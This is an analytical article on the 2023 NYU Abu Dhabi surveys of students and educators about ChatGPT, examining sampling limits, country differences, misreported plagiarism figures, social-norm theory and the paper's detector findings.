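# The 2023 survey of students and educators on using ChatGPT, by Talal Rahwan and colleagues

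## The study and how its two surveys were run

In January 2023 a team at New York University Abu Dhabi ran two surveys asking students and educators what they thought of using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for school work. The five-country survey collected answers from 1,601 people in Brazil, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Abu Dhabi survey collected answers from 151 students and 60 professors at the team's university. Both asked whether using ChatGPT in homework is unethical, whether schools should prohibit it, how it would affect jobs and inequality in education, and whether students meant to use it. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2023) published the results that August in *Scientific Reports*, under the title *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses*.

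Much larger surveys have followed. *Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT* (2025) drew on 23,218 students in 109 countries and territories, and Kapoor, writing for the University of California, describes a study in *Science* of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. People still cite the 2023 surveys because they recorded opinion very early and questioned teachers as well as students. Two of their results are also easy to quote. 74% of students in the five countries said they would use ChatGPT in their next term, and about 70% of professors, all in Abu Dhabi, said they would treat its use as plagiarism.

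OpenAI had released ChatGPT about seven weeks before the five-country survey, and schools were still working out a response. According to Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT*, New York had blocked the chatbot on all school devices and networks, and Los Angeles had done the same while it assessed the risks and benefits. Baltimore County had blocked the site on student devices but said it had not changed any policy. Chicago and Philadelphia had left it open. In Australia, the Group of Eight, an association of research universities, planned "greater use of pen and paper exams" for 2023, according to The Boar's *Australian universities to return to 'pen and paper' exams* (2023), and the Australian National University was turning to laboratory work, fieldwork and oral presentations. According to Klein's *180 Degree Turn* (2023), New York dropped its block in May 2023, so one of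 the bans the survey paper cites as background had ended before the paper came out.

### The rest of the paper, and who did what

The surveys are one part of a three-part paper. In another part, the team compared ChatGPT's course work with that of students. Faculty supplied ten questions from each of 32 courses, with three student answers to each question, and ChatGPT produced three more. Three graders per course marked the answers without knowing that a machine had written half of them. ChatGPT's average grade matched or beat the students' in nine courses. In Introduction to Public Policy, ChatGPT averaged 9.56 and the students 4.39, a result highlighted by Mansour (2023) in *Reading between the ChatGPT battle lines of students and educators*. The paper's discussion section gives the number of courses as 12 (38%) and does not explain the difference. Nine is the safer figure, since the results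 section lists the nine courses by name and the university's account, NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Academic Reality of ChatGPT*, also gives nine.

The remaining part tested two AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. OpenAI's detector labelled 5% of the student answers as AI-written and 49% of ChatGPT's answers as human. GPTZero, a rival product, mislabelled 18% of the student answers and 32% of ChatGPT's. Ibrahim and colleagues counted inconclusive verdicts as "human", reasoning that a teacher could not accuse a student based on one, so the 49% and 32% include inconclusive verdicts. OpenAI has since withdrawn its detector as unreliable, according to The Decoder.

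The paper has 39 authors, all at New York University Abu Dhabi, and most are listed because they contributed course questions and recruited graders. Far fewer worked on the surveys. Their May 2023 preprint includes a statement of who did what. Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki, both computer scientists, conceived the study and designed the research. Kinga Makovi, from the university's Division of Social Science, designed the surveys and ran the one in Abu Dhabi. Hazem Ibrahim, the first author, ran the five-country survey with Zaki. The university's review board approved the research, and all participants gave informed consent.

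### How the team found its respondents

The two surveys shared most of their questions but reached people in very different ways.

| | Five-country survey | Abu Dhabi survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 19–20 January 2023 | 23 January–3 February 2023 |
| Recruitment | Online panels, through SurveyMonkey | The university's own students and professors |
| Numbers | 1,601 people, with a target of at least 200 students and 100 educators per country | 151 students and 60 professors |
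| Share of the whole group | None reported | 7.2% of 2,103 students; 15.2% of 393 professors |
| Language | The official language of each country | Not stated in the paper's methods section |
| Questions added for students | None (this was the base questionnaire) | Grade average, year of study, expectations about other students' use of ChatGPT |
| Questions added for professors | None | Years of teaching, academic division, type of appointment, expectations about treating ChatGPT's use as plagiarism |

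The core of the questionnaire was a list of statements about ChatGPT, which respondents rated on a scale of -2 (strongly disagree), -1 (disagree), 0 (neutral), 1 (agree) and 2 (strongly agree). The paper reports the average for each group. When Ibrahim and colleagues write that the students of a country "believe" something, they mean that the average was above zero, which can happen without a majority agreeing. If 40% of a group strongly agree with a statement and 60% disagree, the average is (0.4 × 2) + (0.6 × -1) = 0.2, which is slightly positive even though most of the group disagrees. An average near zero is also ambiguous, because the group could be either indifferent or evenly divided. Other questions avoid this problem. For example, students answered yes or no when asked whether they would use ChatGPT in the next term, so the paper can report a percentage.

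The team first piloted the questionnaire on Prolific, another online source of survey participants, adding open-ended questions to find out whether anything seemed odd and whether the statements had missed a topic. The pilot ran only in the United States, and the paper describes no pilot for the other four countries, where many people would have read the statements in translation.

The team also identified students and educators differently in the United States. SurveyMonkey could filter its US panel by occupation, and the team selected people whose job was "educator (e.g., teacher, lecturer, professor)" and people with "student status". SurveyMonkey did not offer those filters in Brazil, India, Japan or the United Kingdom. In each of these countries, the team recruited 100 people whose primary role was "Faculty/Teaching Staff" and 200 whose occupation was "studies". The team then kept only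 those who described themselves as current students, or as teachers or professors. An educator in the five-country survey may therefore be a primary school teacher or a university professor.

In Abu Dhabi the team knew exactly which population it was sampling, and it could ask about things that make sense only within one institution. The most important additions were questions about empirical expectations, meaning what a person thinks their peers will do, and normative expectations, meaning what a person thinks their peers believe one should do. Students answered these questions about using ChatGPT for assignments, and professors answered them about treating its use as plagiarism. The team left out students who already knew of the study and professors who had co-authored the paper. This was sensible, but it also removed many of the faculty members who had looked most closely at what ChatGPT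 could do with their own course questions.

### What the samples can represent

A random sample gives every member of a population a known chance of selection, which lets a pollster generalise from a few hundred people to millions. Online panels of volunteers are not random samples. SurveyMonkey's *Non-probability sampling* describes the company's panel, Audience, as a non-probability sample, meaning that some members of the population have no chance of taking part. The company argues that a well-run non-probability sample can be as good as a random one.

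SurveyMonkey gives more detail in *ESOMAR 37*, its August 2023 answers to standard questions from buyers of online samples. As of 2022, about 80% of the company's American respondents came from a phone app that pays in gift cards or charity donations, and another 15% from a website that gives to charity on the respondent's behalf. Outside the United States, every respondent came from other companies' panels. If Brazilian students answered differently from American ones, part of the gap could therefore come from differences in who joins each panel, as well as from the difference in filters.

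According to the same document, members of SurveyMonkey's American panels learned nothing about a survey before opening it, and software assigned them at random to one of the surveys they qualified for. The American sample is therefore unlikely to have filled up with people who had gone looking for a survey about ChatGPT.

The best evidence on how inaccurate volunteer panels can be comes from the United States. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online surveys of US adults, three with randomly recruited panels and three with volunteers. The volunteer samples did especially badly on adults aged 18 to 29, which matters for a survey of students. One cause is people who rush through surveys for the reward and answer untruthfully. Pew notes that these people disproportionately claim to be young, and that they most distort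 the results of questions about rare attitudes and behaviours. Having already used ChatGPT may have been one of those behaviours, since it was seven weeks old. Saying that one would use it was not rare, so the 74% figure is probably less affected by such answers.

Ibrahim and colleagues defend the platform by citing earlier studies that found it valid for academic research, and they note that it verifies email addresses and locations. Those checks help against bots and duplicate entries but do less to stop people who falsely claim to be students to qualify. The team's own filter also relied on what respondents said about themselves.

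The size of each national sample also limits the survey's precision. Even a random sample of 200 students would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way on a yes-or-no question, not counting any bias from the panel. The target sample size was the same for every country, although India has many times more students than the United Kingdom. An average across the five countries therefore gives each country similar weight and does not represent the views of all their students combined, or of students worldwide.

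Because respondents came from all levels of education, the authors repeated the analysis with only undergraduates, postgraduates and university-level educators, and found "broadly similar results". This suggests that the findings did not depend on including school pupils and schoolteachers. It doesn't show how well the panels represent university students, because the narrower analysis used fewer people from the same panels.

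The Abu Dhabi survey, by contrast, had a small, well-defined population, but roughly 93% of students and 85% of professors did not answer. Even if the respondents had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be up to 12 percentage points either way for the 60 professors, out of 393, and about eight for the 151 students. But the respondents were volunteers, and the team does not explain in the methods section how it invited them. If professors with strong feelings about ChatGPT were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how settled faculty opinion was. The survey also covered only one university, with its own mix of students and its own rules, so it provides limited evidence about professors elsewhere.

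If outside researchers had the individual answers, they could examine several of these problems, for example by turning the agreement averages back into percentages or weighting the countries by their number of students. Ibrahim and colleagues state that all the data used in their analysis are in a public GitHub repository. The description of that repository, which belongs to the account comnetsAD, lists the course answers from students and from ChatGPT, the material for the detector tests, and a file of grades, but no survey answers. Anyone checking the survey results has to work from the published figures and summary tables.

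## What students and educators in five countries answered

The survey's best-known result comes from asking students, "Considering your next term of studies, would you use ChatGPT to assist with your ..." On average across the five countries, 74% said yes and 26% said no.

The wording is so broad that a student who planned to have ChatGPT write every essay would answer yes, and so would one who expected to ask it a single question about photosynthesis. Later evidence suggests that many students had fairly modest uses in mind. *Higher education students' perceptions of ChatGPT* reports that in early 2024 students mainly used it for brainstorming, summarising texts and finding research articles. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026) cites an early survey of 480 computer science undergraduates at three Indian institutes, who used it to gather information, summarise and write code. Much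 of this would be within course rules, though some courses would forbid some of it.

Ibrahim and colleagues write that students would use ChatGPT for "homework and assignments", but their survey question was broader. GovTech likewise reported that 74% of students would use it "to help with their assignments", and Rahwan also spoke of assignments in an interview with Mansour. The answers support a weaker claim, that about three quarters of the students surveyed expected to find some use for ChatGPT in their studies.

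The team also asked students what percentage of their peers would use ChatGPT in their studies, and asked educators the same about their own students. On average, both groups guessed lower than the share of students who said they would use it, and NYU Abu Dhabi adds that educators did so in all five countries. Nobody measured how many students later used it. The gap doesn't show that educators misjudged their own classes, because some taught young children, and a primary school teacher who guessed 10% may well have been right.

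### How far the countries differed

In both Brazil and India, 94% of students said they would use ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues give no separate percentages for Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in their text, but if each country counts equally toward the overall average of 74%, those three average about 61%. The five percentages would then add up to 5 × 74 = 370, and subtracting 2 × 94 = 188 for Brazil and India leaves 182 for the other three.

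The samples were not exactly equal in size, but this makes little difference. The team's minimum targets add up to 1,500 people, and it surveyed 1,601. The average for the other three countries would be about 57% if all 101 extra respondents were students in Brazil and India, and about 63% if they were all students in the other three.

The overall figure of 74% therefore combines two countries where nearly every student said yes with three where roughly three in five did. It does not accurately reflect what British or American students intended in January 2023.

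### The eight statements

The main results also include eight statements that students and educators rated on the agreement scale. Three concern ethics, three concern jobs and two concern inequality. In the table, "agreed" means a group's average rating was above zero.

| Statement about ChatGPT | Who agreed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Students should acknowledge using it in school work | Students and educators generally | No group singled out |
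| Using it in homework is unethical | Students in India and the US | Students in Brazil |
| Schools should prohibit it in school work | Students in India and the US | Students in Brazil |
| I can outsource mundane tasks to it in my job | Students in all five countries; educators in Brazil and India | Educators in Japan, the UK and the US |
| I need it to be more competitive in my job | Educators in India, and Indian students more than any others | Educators in the other four countries |
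| It will take my job in the future | Students and educators in India | Students and educators in the other four countries |
| It will make non-native English speakers more competitive as students | Students and educators generally | No group singled out |
| It will reduce inequality in education | Educators in Brazil and Japan | Educators in India, the UK and the US |

The only ethical point respondents generally agreed on was that students should say when they have used ChatGPT. Those who saw it as a legitimate tool could want students to cite it as they would a book, and those who wanted a ban could also agree, because they might think that hiding its use makes the offence worse. The agreement therefore does not mean that respondents generally approved of using ChatGPT as long as students disclosed it.

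The statements about jobs are harder to compare between students and educators, because educators were judging the effect on teaching and students the effect on whatever career they hoped to have. Students and educators in India were the only ones who worried that ChatGPT would take their jobs, and India's educators were the only ones who thought they needed it to stay competitive. These views are compatible, since someone who expects a tool to transform their profession has good reason to fear it and also to learn how to use it.

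Educators in Brazil and Japan expected ChatGPT to reduce inequality, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these are the two non-English-speaking countries in the sample. A link to language is plausible, because respondents widely thought the tool would help people who are not native speakers of English. But most Indians are not native speakers either, and Indian educators did not expect ChatGPT to reduce inequality. With only five countries, a coincidence is also quite possible. If exactly two countries agreed by chance, the probability that they would be Brazil and Japan is one in ten. Educators could also believe that ChatGPT helps non-native speakers without reducing inequality overall, for example because wealthier students have better access to it.

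Differences between countries on an agreement scale can also arise because people in some countries agree more readily with a statement, whatever it says. Tellis and Chandrasekaran (2010) surveyed 5,569 people in 15 countries for *Does Culture Matter?* and found that this habit, called yea-saying, was strongest in Brazil and India, while the opposite habit, nay-saying, was strongest in the Netherlands and Japan. Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarises a study of 26 countries in which Japanese respondents were the least likely to agree and the most likely to choose the middle of the scale.

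This closely matches the pattern of stated intention, which is high in Brazil and India and, as the regression described below shows, low in Japan. Some of the gap between countries may therefore reflect how people answer surveys in general. The same research makes other results more convincing, though, because respondents answered against their country's usual tendency. Brazilian students rejected the statements that using ChatGPT is unethical and that schools should prohibit it, and Japanese educators agreed that it would reduce inequality.

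### Why Indian students objected to ChatGPT and still planned to use it

Indian students agreed, on average, that using ChatGPT in homework is unethical and that schools should prohibit it, yet 94% said they would use it. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that students intended to use ChatGPT "despite ethical considerations", and they warn of effects beyond the university, citing studies that link academic misconduct to dishonesty at work. The comparison with Brazil gives their conclusion some support, because Brazilian students took the opposite view of the ethics and were just as likely to say they would use ChatGPT. Moral disapproval therefore does not seem to have held Indian students back.

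This reading requires the people who objected to be the same people who planned to use ChatGPT. Some students almost certainly did both, because only 6% of Indian students said they did not plan to use it. If all of that 6% strongly agreed that using ChatGPT is unethical, and no one who planned to use it agreed at all, the average could be above zero only if more than 87% of the intending users had answered "neutral", which is hard to believe. The students who objected but planned to use it anyway may still have been a minority, since a positive average does not require a majority to agree.

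The authors' reading also requires students to have had the same kind of use in mind for both answers. It is weaker on this point because the ethical statement was about homework, while the question about intention was about studies in general. A student could think it wrong to hand in ChatGPT's answers but see nothing wrong with asking it to explain a lecture.

Students do draw distinctions of this kind. In *Did Alice Do Wrong?*, Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (2026) gave 262 students in Canada and 48 in South Korea eight short stories about Alice, a student on a beginners' programming course who uses an AI tool for an assignment. In one story she reads the AI's code, closes the window and writes her own, while in another she pastes the AI's code into her work. The students rated how far they agreed that Alice had acted unethically. Their ratings depended more on how much AI-written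 code was in the final assignment than on how well she understood it or when she used the tool. The Canadian students were taking an introductory programming course and the South Koreans data science courses, and none were in India, so the study shows only that "using AI" is too vague a description for many students to judge.

Students may also judge their own use more kindly than other people's. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports that most of the engineering students surveyed considered their own use of chatbots ethical. When asked to pick up to three main concerns about the technology, 54% of 862 students chose dishonest use. About 92% still supported using it in academic settings. An Indian student who agreed that using ChatGPT in homework is unethical may likewise have been thinking of classmates who cheat.

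Competition could explain why students would want a ban on ChatGPT and still use it. A student who gives it up while everyone else has it falls behind, so it makes sense to use it while it is allowed but prefer a rule that stops everyone. Indian students agreed more than students in the other countries that they would need ChatGPT to be competitive in their jobs. This fits the explanation, although the statement was about work rather than grades.

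Some students may also have tended to agree with whatever they were asked, which would lead them to call ChatGPT unethical, support a ban and still say yes to using it. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Indian educators rejected the statement about inequality.

The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart. To do so, the team would have had to ask the students who said yes which tasks they had in mind and whether they thought each was acceptable.

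### Reasons for and against using it

Students who said they would use ChatGPT mainly wanted to improve their skills and save time. Among those who said they would not, the main reasons were not knowing how to use it and seeing no need for it. Ethical objections and fear of a penalty were less important.

The second result is very weak evidence about Brazil and India, because few students there were explaining why they would not use ChatGPT. With about 200 students in each country, roughly 260 in total said no. Only about 24 of them were in Brazil or India, and the rest were in Japan, the United Kingdom or the United States. In India, where students' views and plans seemed to conflict most, only about a dozen students could have given ethics as a reason.

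Few students feared a penalty in January 2023, probably because many schools had not yet decided on rules. Not knowing how to use a chatbot is a temporary obstacle, so some of the 26% were likely to change their minds once they had seen it work. The reasons in favour also need caution, because "improving my skills" is a more respectable answer than "getting out of work", even in an anonymous survey.

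Westermann (2023), then vice-chancellor of New York University Abu Dhabi, wrote in *After a year of ChatGPT* that students have some ethical qualms about cheating but regard plagiarism as the universities' problem to solve. This is a university leader's impression of student opinion, and it goes further than the survey's figures on reasons, which show only that ethics was not the main thing holding students back.

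### Which students were more likely to say yes

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a regression, a calculation that estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. The outcome was a student's answer to the question about next term, and the characteristics included country, experience with ChatGPT and social class. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the model has roughly this form:

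*chance of saying yes = starting value + country + experience + social class + other characteristics*

The results for country are relative to American students, and those for class are relative to upper-class students. For example, a hypothetical value of 0.20 for Brazil would mean that a Brazilian student was 20 percentage points more likely to say yes than an American student who was the same on every other variable in the model.

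Students in Brazil and India were significantly more likely than American students to say they would use ChatGPT, and students in Japan were significantly less likely. "Significantly" here means by more than chance variation between samples would easily produce. Students who had already used ChatGPT were more likely to plan to use it again, but having only heard of it made no significant difference. Students from poor and working-class backgrounds were more likely than upper-class students to say they would use it.

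The method, ordinary least squares, fits straight lines, so it can predict probabilities above 100%. Where 94% of a country's students say yes, this can happen for some of them, such as Brazilians who had already tried ChatGPT. This is a reason to rely more on the direction of the results than on their exact size.

These results don't show what caused students to say yes, because the team did not give ChatGPT to some students and withhold it from others. The students who had tried it within seven weeks of its release were probably already keener on new technology, which could explain both their early use and their plans. Trying ChatGPT may also have persuaded some of them, but the regression can't separate the two effects. The differences between countries could reflect real differences in opinion, but they could also come from how readily people say yes in surveys, from translation or from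 how SurveyMonkey recruited people in each place.

The result on social class is the most surprising, because wealthier students are often the first to benefit from new technology. ChatGPT was free, and poorer students may have had more to gain from it if they could not afford tutors, but the survey did not test that explanation. Students described their own class, and "working class" means different things in India and the United Kingdom. Few people in most surveys call themselves upper class, so the comparison may depend on a small number of students. Students who are more willing to use ChatGPT also may not use it more. Wonkhe's *Appendix* (2026) found that students eligible for means-tested funding were nine percentage points less likely than others to use AI on assessed work.

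## What professors in Abu Dhabi said about plagiarism

Ibrahim and colleagues put the same four questions to students and professors at their own university, asking students about using ChatGPT for assignments and professors about treating its use as plagiarism. They found a majority in favor on every question.

| | Students: using ChatGPT for assignments | Professors: treating its use as plagiarism |
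|---|---|---|
| Plan to do it | 57% | 69% |
| Expect their peers to do it | 64% | 71% |
| Think one should do it | 61% | 72% |
| Expect their peers to think one should | 55% | 73% |

The 57% is well below the 74% in the five countries, but the question there was about studies in general.

Both groups also rated the eight statements from the five-country survey. Professors gave higher agreement ratings than students to all three statements about ethics, and students gave higher ratings to the statements about jobs and inequality. Both groups thought that students should acknowledge using ChatGPT, and neither expected it to take their jobs.

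Most students planned to use ChatGPT for their studies, whatever their discipline, socioeconomic status or grade average, leaving aside those who preferred not to disclose their grades. But most professors planned to treat its use as plagiarism, however long they had taught and whatever their type of appointment. Engineering was the only discipline without such a majority. Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain this exception, and it may not need explaining. If the 60 professors were spread evenly over four disciplines, each would have 15, and one person could decide whether there was a majority.

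### How firm the majorities are

For a random sample, the usual margin of error on a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who said yes and n is the number who answered. For the professors' plans, this is 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31/60), or about 12 percentage points. The true figure would probably be between 57% and 81%, which is still a majority.

The students' majority might not hold across the whole university. The margin of error on 57% of 151 students is about eight points, which gives a range of 49% to 65%. That 57% is 86 students, and if 11 of them had answered differently, there would have been no majority. The evidence is weaker for the 55% who expected their peers to approve, with a range of 47% to 63%. Allowing for the small size of the university narrows these ranges slightly, but both still start below half.

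These calculations make the survey look more reliable than it is, because the respondents were volunteers. About 41 of the 60 professors planned to treat the use of ChatGPT as plagiarism. That would be the majority view among all 393 professors if at least about 47% of the 333 outside the sample shared it. That seems likely enough, but the survey can't confirm it. For a majority of all students to plan to use ChatGPT, about 49% of the 1,952 outside the sample would have had to plan to use it, so the 151 who answered barely affect whether there was a majority.

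The professors' percentages of 69% and 71% don't correspond to any whole number of people out of 60, since 41 is 68%, 42 is 70% and 43 is 72%. Some professors may have skipped a question, in which case the margins of error would be slightly wider.

### The misplaced 70% figure

Several accounts of the study round the professors' result to 70% and attribute it to the wrong survey. NYU Abu Dhabi gives the figure in a sentence about educators "across all surveyed nations". Mansour introduces the 1,601 participants in five countries and then reports that 70% of "the surveyed educators" would treat the use of ChatGPT as plagiarism. The Decoder's *ChatGPT scores equal to or better than students* also presents the figure as a finding of the five-country survey.

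The paper's main text gives a plagiarism figure only for the professors in Abu Dhabi, and its methods section lists the plagiarism questions among those added for Abu Dhabi. The 70% therefore represents about 41 people at one university. The five-country survey aimed for at least 500 educators, many of whom may have been schoolteachers, and the main text doesn't show how many of them would have considered it plagiarism to use ChatGPT.

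In the abstract, Rahwan and his colleagues introduce both surveys in one sentence and then report an "emerging consensus" among educators to treat the use of ChatGPT as plagiarism, without saying that this result comes from the smaller survey. Someone who reads only the abstract would reasonably but wrongly assume that the result covers all five countries.

### What counted as plagiarism

Plagiarism usually means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. By that definition, a student who writes "ChatGPT drafted this paragraph" has not plagiarised, although the student may have broken another course rule. The paper's main text does not specify whether "treating its use as plagiarism" included openly acknowledged use.

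The professors' other answers suggest that many were thinking of unacknowledged use. On average, they agreed that students should acknowledge using ChatGPT, which would be strange to ask for if acknowledged use were also an offence. But some professors may have wanted acknowledgement and still objected to any use. And because the agreement was an average, the professors who cared most about acknowledgement may not be the ones who planned to treat use as plagiarism.

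The answer matters because Ibrahim and colleagues see an "inherent conflict" between students, who have reason to hide their use of ChatGPT, and professors, who are eager to detect it. If professors objected only to hidden use, a student could avoid the conflict by disclosing it. But disclosure was the one rule that both groups supported, and the students who followed it would be the easiest to punish if professors objected to all use.

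"Use" is just as vague. A student who planned to have ChatGPT check an essay's grammar and a professor who planned to penalise essays written by ChatGPT would each have added to their group's majority, even though their views don't conflict. Professors do distinguish between such cases when a survey includes the option. The Williams Record, the student newspaper of Williams College in the United States, describes its own survey in *AI is here to stay but faculty are split*. Over half of the professors who responded allowed students to use AI, the vast majority of them with specific restrictions. Some allowed it for explaining course content, summarising readings or helping with writing, but no single use had everyone's approval.

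"Treat as plagiarism" could mean anything from a lower mark to a formal charge. The Decoder changed the phrase to "report", which is a stronger commitment than the professors made. A professor who regards something as plagiarism may settle the matter privately or, with no reliable way to prove it, do nothing.

### What makes a shared practice a norm

Ibrahim and colleagues infer that two norms were "likely to emerge", one among students in favour of using ChatGPT and one among professors in favour of treating its use as plagiarism. They draw on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's theory. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* calls it the currently dominant framework for understanding social norms.

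Bicchieri's formal definition appears in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule of behaviour R, a population P and a type of situation S. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet both of these conditions:

1. They know that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. They prefer to follow R in those situations, provided that (a) they believe enough of P follows it, and (b) they believe enough of P expects them to follow it, and may be willing to punish them if they don't.

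Belief (a) is an empirical expectation and belief (b) a normative one. The word "provided" makes the preference conditional, so people who follow a norm would stop if they believed that others no longer followed it or no longer expected them to. A norm can also exist without anyone following it, if enough people would conform under the right conditions but believe those conditions are not met.

*Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild*, contrasts this with habits that people merely happen to share. Nearly everyone uses an umbrella in the rain, and everyone knows that others do, but people would keep using umbrellas if their neighbours stopped. Bicchieri calls such a practice a custom. She calls a practice a descriptive norm if it depends on empirical expectations alone, as when people wear a fashionable shoe because others are wearing it, even if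 nobody thinks they ought to. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) uses the term "moral rule" for a rule that rests on a person's own belief about what is right.

Two professors in Abu Dhabi could plan to treat the use of ChatGPT as plagiarism, think this was right and expect their colleagues to agree, but for different reasons. One would do it even if every colleague let students use ChatGPT freely, while the other would stop as soon as the rest of the department did. They would give the same answers to all four questions, but only the second has the conditional preference that a social norm requires.

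### Whether the survey shows two norms emerging

Ibrahim and colleagues say they investigated whether people prefer to conform if they expect most of their peers to do so. The four answers they report do not measure this. The answers cover what respondents planned to do, what they thought was right and what they expected of others, but not what respondents would do if their expectations changed.

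For research on child marriage, Bicchieri and colleagues propose a set of questions much like those in Abu Dhabi, covering people's behaviour, their own opinion of it and both kinds of expectation, along with a question about its practical advantages. They warn that the answers cannot give a final diagnosis, because someone may hold an expectation without acting on it. To find out whether expectations influence behaviour, researchers have to change the expectations and see whether behaviour changes.

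They describe an experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao that did so. Each participant received $10 to divide with another person, who could not refuse. The researchers first told some participants that 60% of the people in an earlier session had shared the money roughly equally, and told others that 60% had kept nearly all of it. Both statements were true because they described different sessions. Other participants learned what earlier players had said one should do. The information shifted participants' expectations and behaviour. For example, when a participant's estimate of how many others would share fairly rose from 45% to 50%, their own chance of doing so rose by about 6%.

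Where an experiment of this kind is impractical, Bicchieri and colleagues recommend short stories about an invented person. In one, a father must decide whether his 15-year-old daughter should marry, and the researchers vary what other families in the village do or approve of. A similar test in Abu Dhabi could have used a story about a professor who discovers that a student used ChatGPT. Half the respondents would read that most colleagues treat this as plagiarism, and the other half that most ignore it. If both halves predicted the same response from the professor, this would suggest that professors were acting on their own convictions or on a formal rule.

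The published totals also don't show how many people held both expectations. If they are read as shares of respondents, 64% of students expected their peers to use ChatGPT and 55% expected their peers to think one should. Since 64 + 55 = 119, at least 19% of students must have held both expectations, and at most 55% could have. For professors, the range is 44% to 71%. The theory sets no exact threshold, but Bicchieri and colleagues suggest thinking of expectations about at least a majority. Neither range guarantees that most of the group held both expectations. A cross-tabulation of the individual answers would show how many did, and whether the professors who expected their colleagues to act were more likely to plan to act themselves, but such a link would not prove that the expectation caused the plan.

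The professors' answers about themselves and about their colleagues differ by no more than two percentage points. They may have known their colleagues well, or they may have assumed that everyone thought as they did. In January 2023 they had little else to go on, since few could have seen a colleague deal with a case. In *The Rules We Live By*, empirical expectations come from watching what people do over a long period. Bicchieri and colleagues note that people with no incentive to guess carefully may project their own views onto others, and therefore favour paying respondents for accurate guesses.

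The theory fits the students less well than the professors. *The Rules We Live By* reserves social norms for situations where people's interests partly conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating, and following the rule often means giving something up. Using ChatGPT saves a student time, so no norm is needed to explain it. Students in the five countries said they used it mainly to improve their skills and save time, and those reasons would apply whatever their classmates did. Their use therefore looks more like a custom, although students who used it for fear of falling behind would be responding to others.

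The word "should" is also ambiguous. In Bicchieri's theory, normative expectations concern obligations, not practical advice. The 61% of students who said that one should use ChatGPT for assignments probably meant that it was acceptable or a good idea. They would be unlikely to condemn a classmate who wrote an essay without it. Ibrahim and colleagues use softer wording in their discussion, writing that students believe their peers would "approve" of its use. Such approval could help a practice spread, but it puts no pressure on anyone who prefers not to join in.

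Professors' individual interests do conflict with their shared interest. Pursuing a suspected case takes time and may lead to a dispute with the student, while the whole university benefits from a degree that people trust. Each professor could save effort by leaving the work to others. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* explains that when a rule is burdensome to follow, expecting others to follow it may not be enough, and people may also need to believe that others think they ought to. The best evidence for the authors' forecast is therefore that 73% of professors expected their colleagues to think the use of ChatGPT should be treated as plagiarism.

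Even so, the professors might have been preparing to enforce a written policy. Bicchieri's definition covers only informal rules, and universities generally have formal ones against plagiarism. A professor who planned to apply such a rule to ChatGPT might stop if the university changed it, regardless of what colleagues thought.

The authors' inference is easier to defend if "norm" is defined more loosely. Many psychologists use "descriptive norm" for whatever most people do, a definition that *Diagnosing Norms* rejects as too vague. Under that definition, it is reasonable to predict a norm when most people plan to do something and think it right, provided that they carry out their plans. The professors' majority then supports the forecast better than the students' does, because the forecast for students rests on the 57% who planned to use ChatGPT and the 55% who expected approval, and the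 margins of error for both figures extend below half.

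## The authors' policy conclusions and later evidence

Ibrahim and colleagues draw on the surveys and the other two parts of their paper to argue that universities face a serious problem. Most students plan to use ChatGPT and most professors plan to treat its use as plagiarism, which gives students a reason to hide it. Professors will struggle to prove their suspicions, because AI-text detectors make many mistakes and students can easily fool them. ChatGPT can also earn good marks in some courses, so homework grades will no longer reflect what students know.

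To test how easily students could fool the detectors, the team put ChatGPT's answers through Quillbot, a paraphrasing tool. GPTZero then missed 95% of the answers and OpenAI's detector missed 98%. The team tried every Quillbot mode and counted an answer as missed if any version went undetected, so these rates apply to a student who is willing to keep trying.

The authors worry about grades because scholarships, jobs and sometimes salaries depend on them. Feedback also becomes less useful if the student didn't do the work, and a university's reputation suffers if its graduates lack the skills their grades suggest.

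The authors have doubts about all the obvious remedies. They expect the most common response will be to treat the use of ChatGPT as plagiarism, but they call current detection measures "futile". Several American school districts and China had banned access to ChatGPT, and the authors say nobody knows how well such bans can be enforced. Handwritten and oral exams would make cheating harder, but returning to them could undo decades of work on alternatives to high-stakes exams, which disadvantage some students, including minorities.

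The paper does not propose a policy and describes it as unclear whether universities should integrate ChatGPT at all. Rahwan and Zaki went further in The Independent's *AI can write better university assignments than students, report suggests*, saying that educators should "integrate, rather than prevent" the use of AI in schoolwork and that institutions needed to "urgently craft appropriate academic integrity policies". Rahwan also told Mansour that students would still need to learn to express ideas in their own words, and that depending totally on ChatGPT threatened this ability.

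The failure of detectors does not mean that professors should integrate AI into their courses. A professor who allows AI in homework no longer needs to detect it, but the grade still doesn't show what a student can do alone. The professor could just as reasonably stop counting homework towards the grade. In their remarks, Rahwan and Zaki don't specify which uses to allow or how to assess students once AI is part of the course.

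### Most students did go on to use AI

Later surveys strongly support the first step of the argument. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, which the polling company Savanta ran in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. The results are weighted to match the student population. In the poll, 94% of students had used generative AI to help with assessed work, compared with 89% in the 2025 edition and 53% in the 2024 edition.

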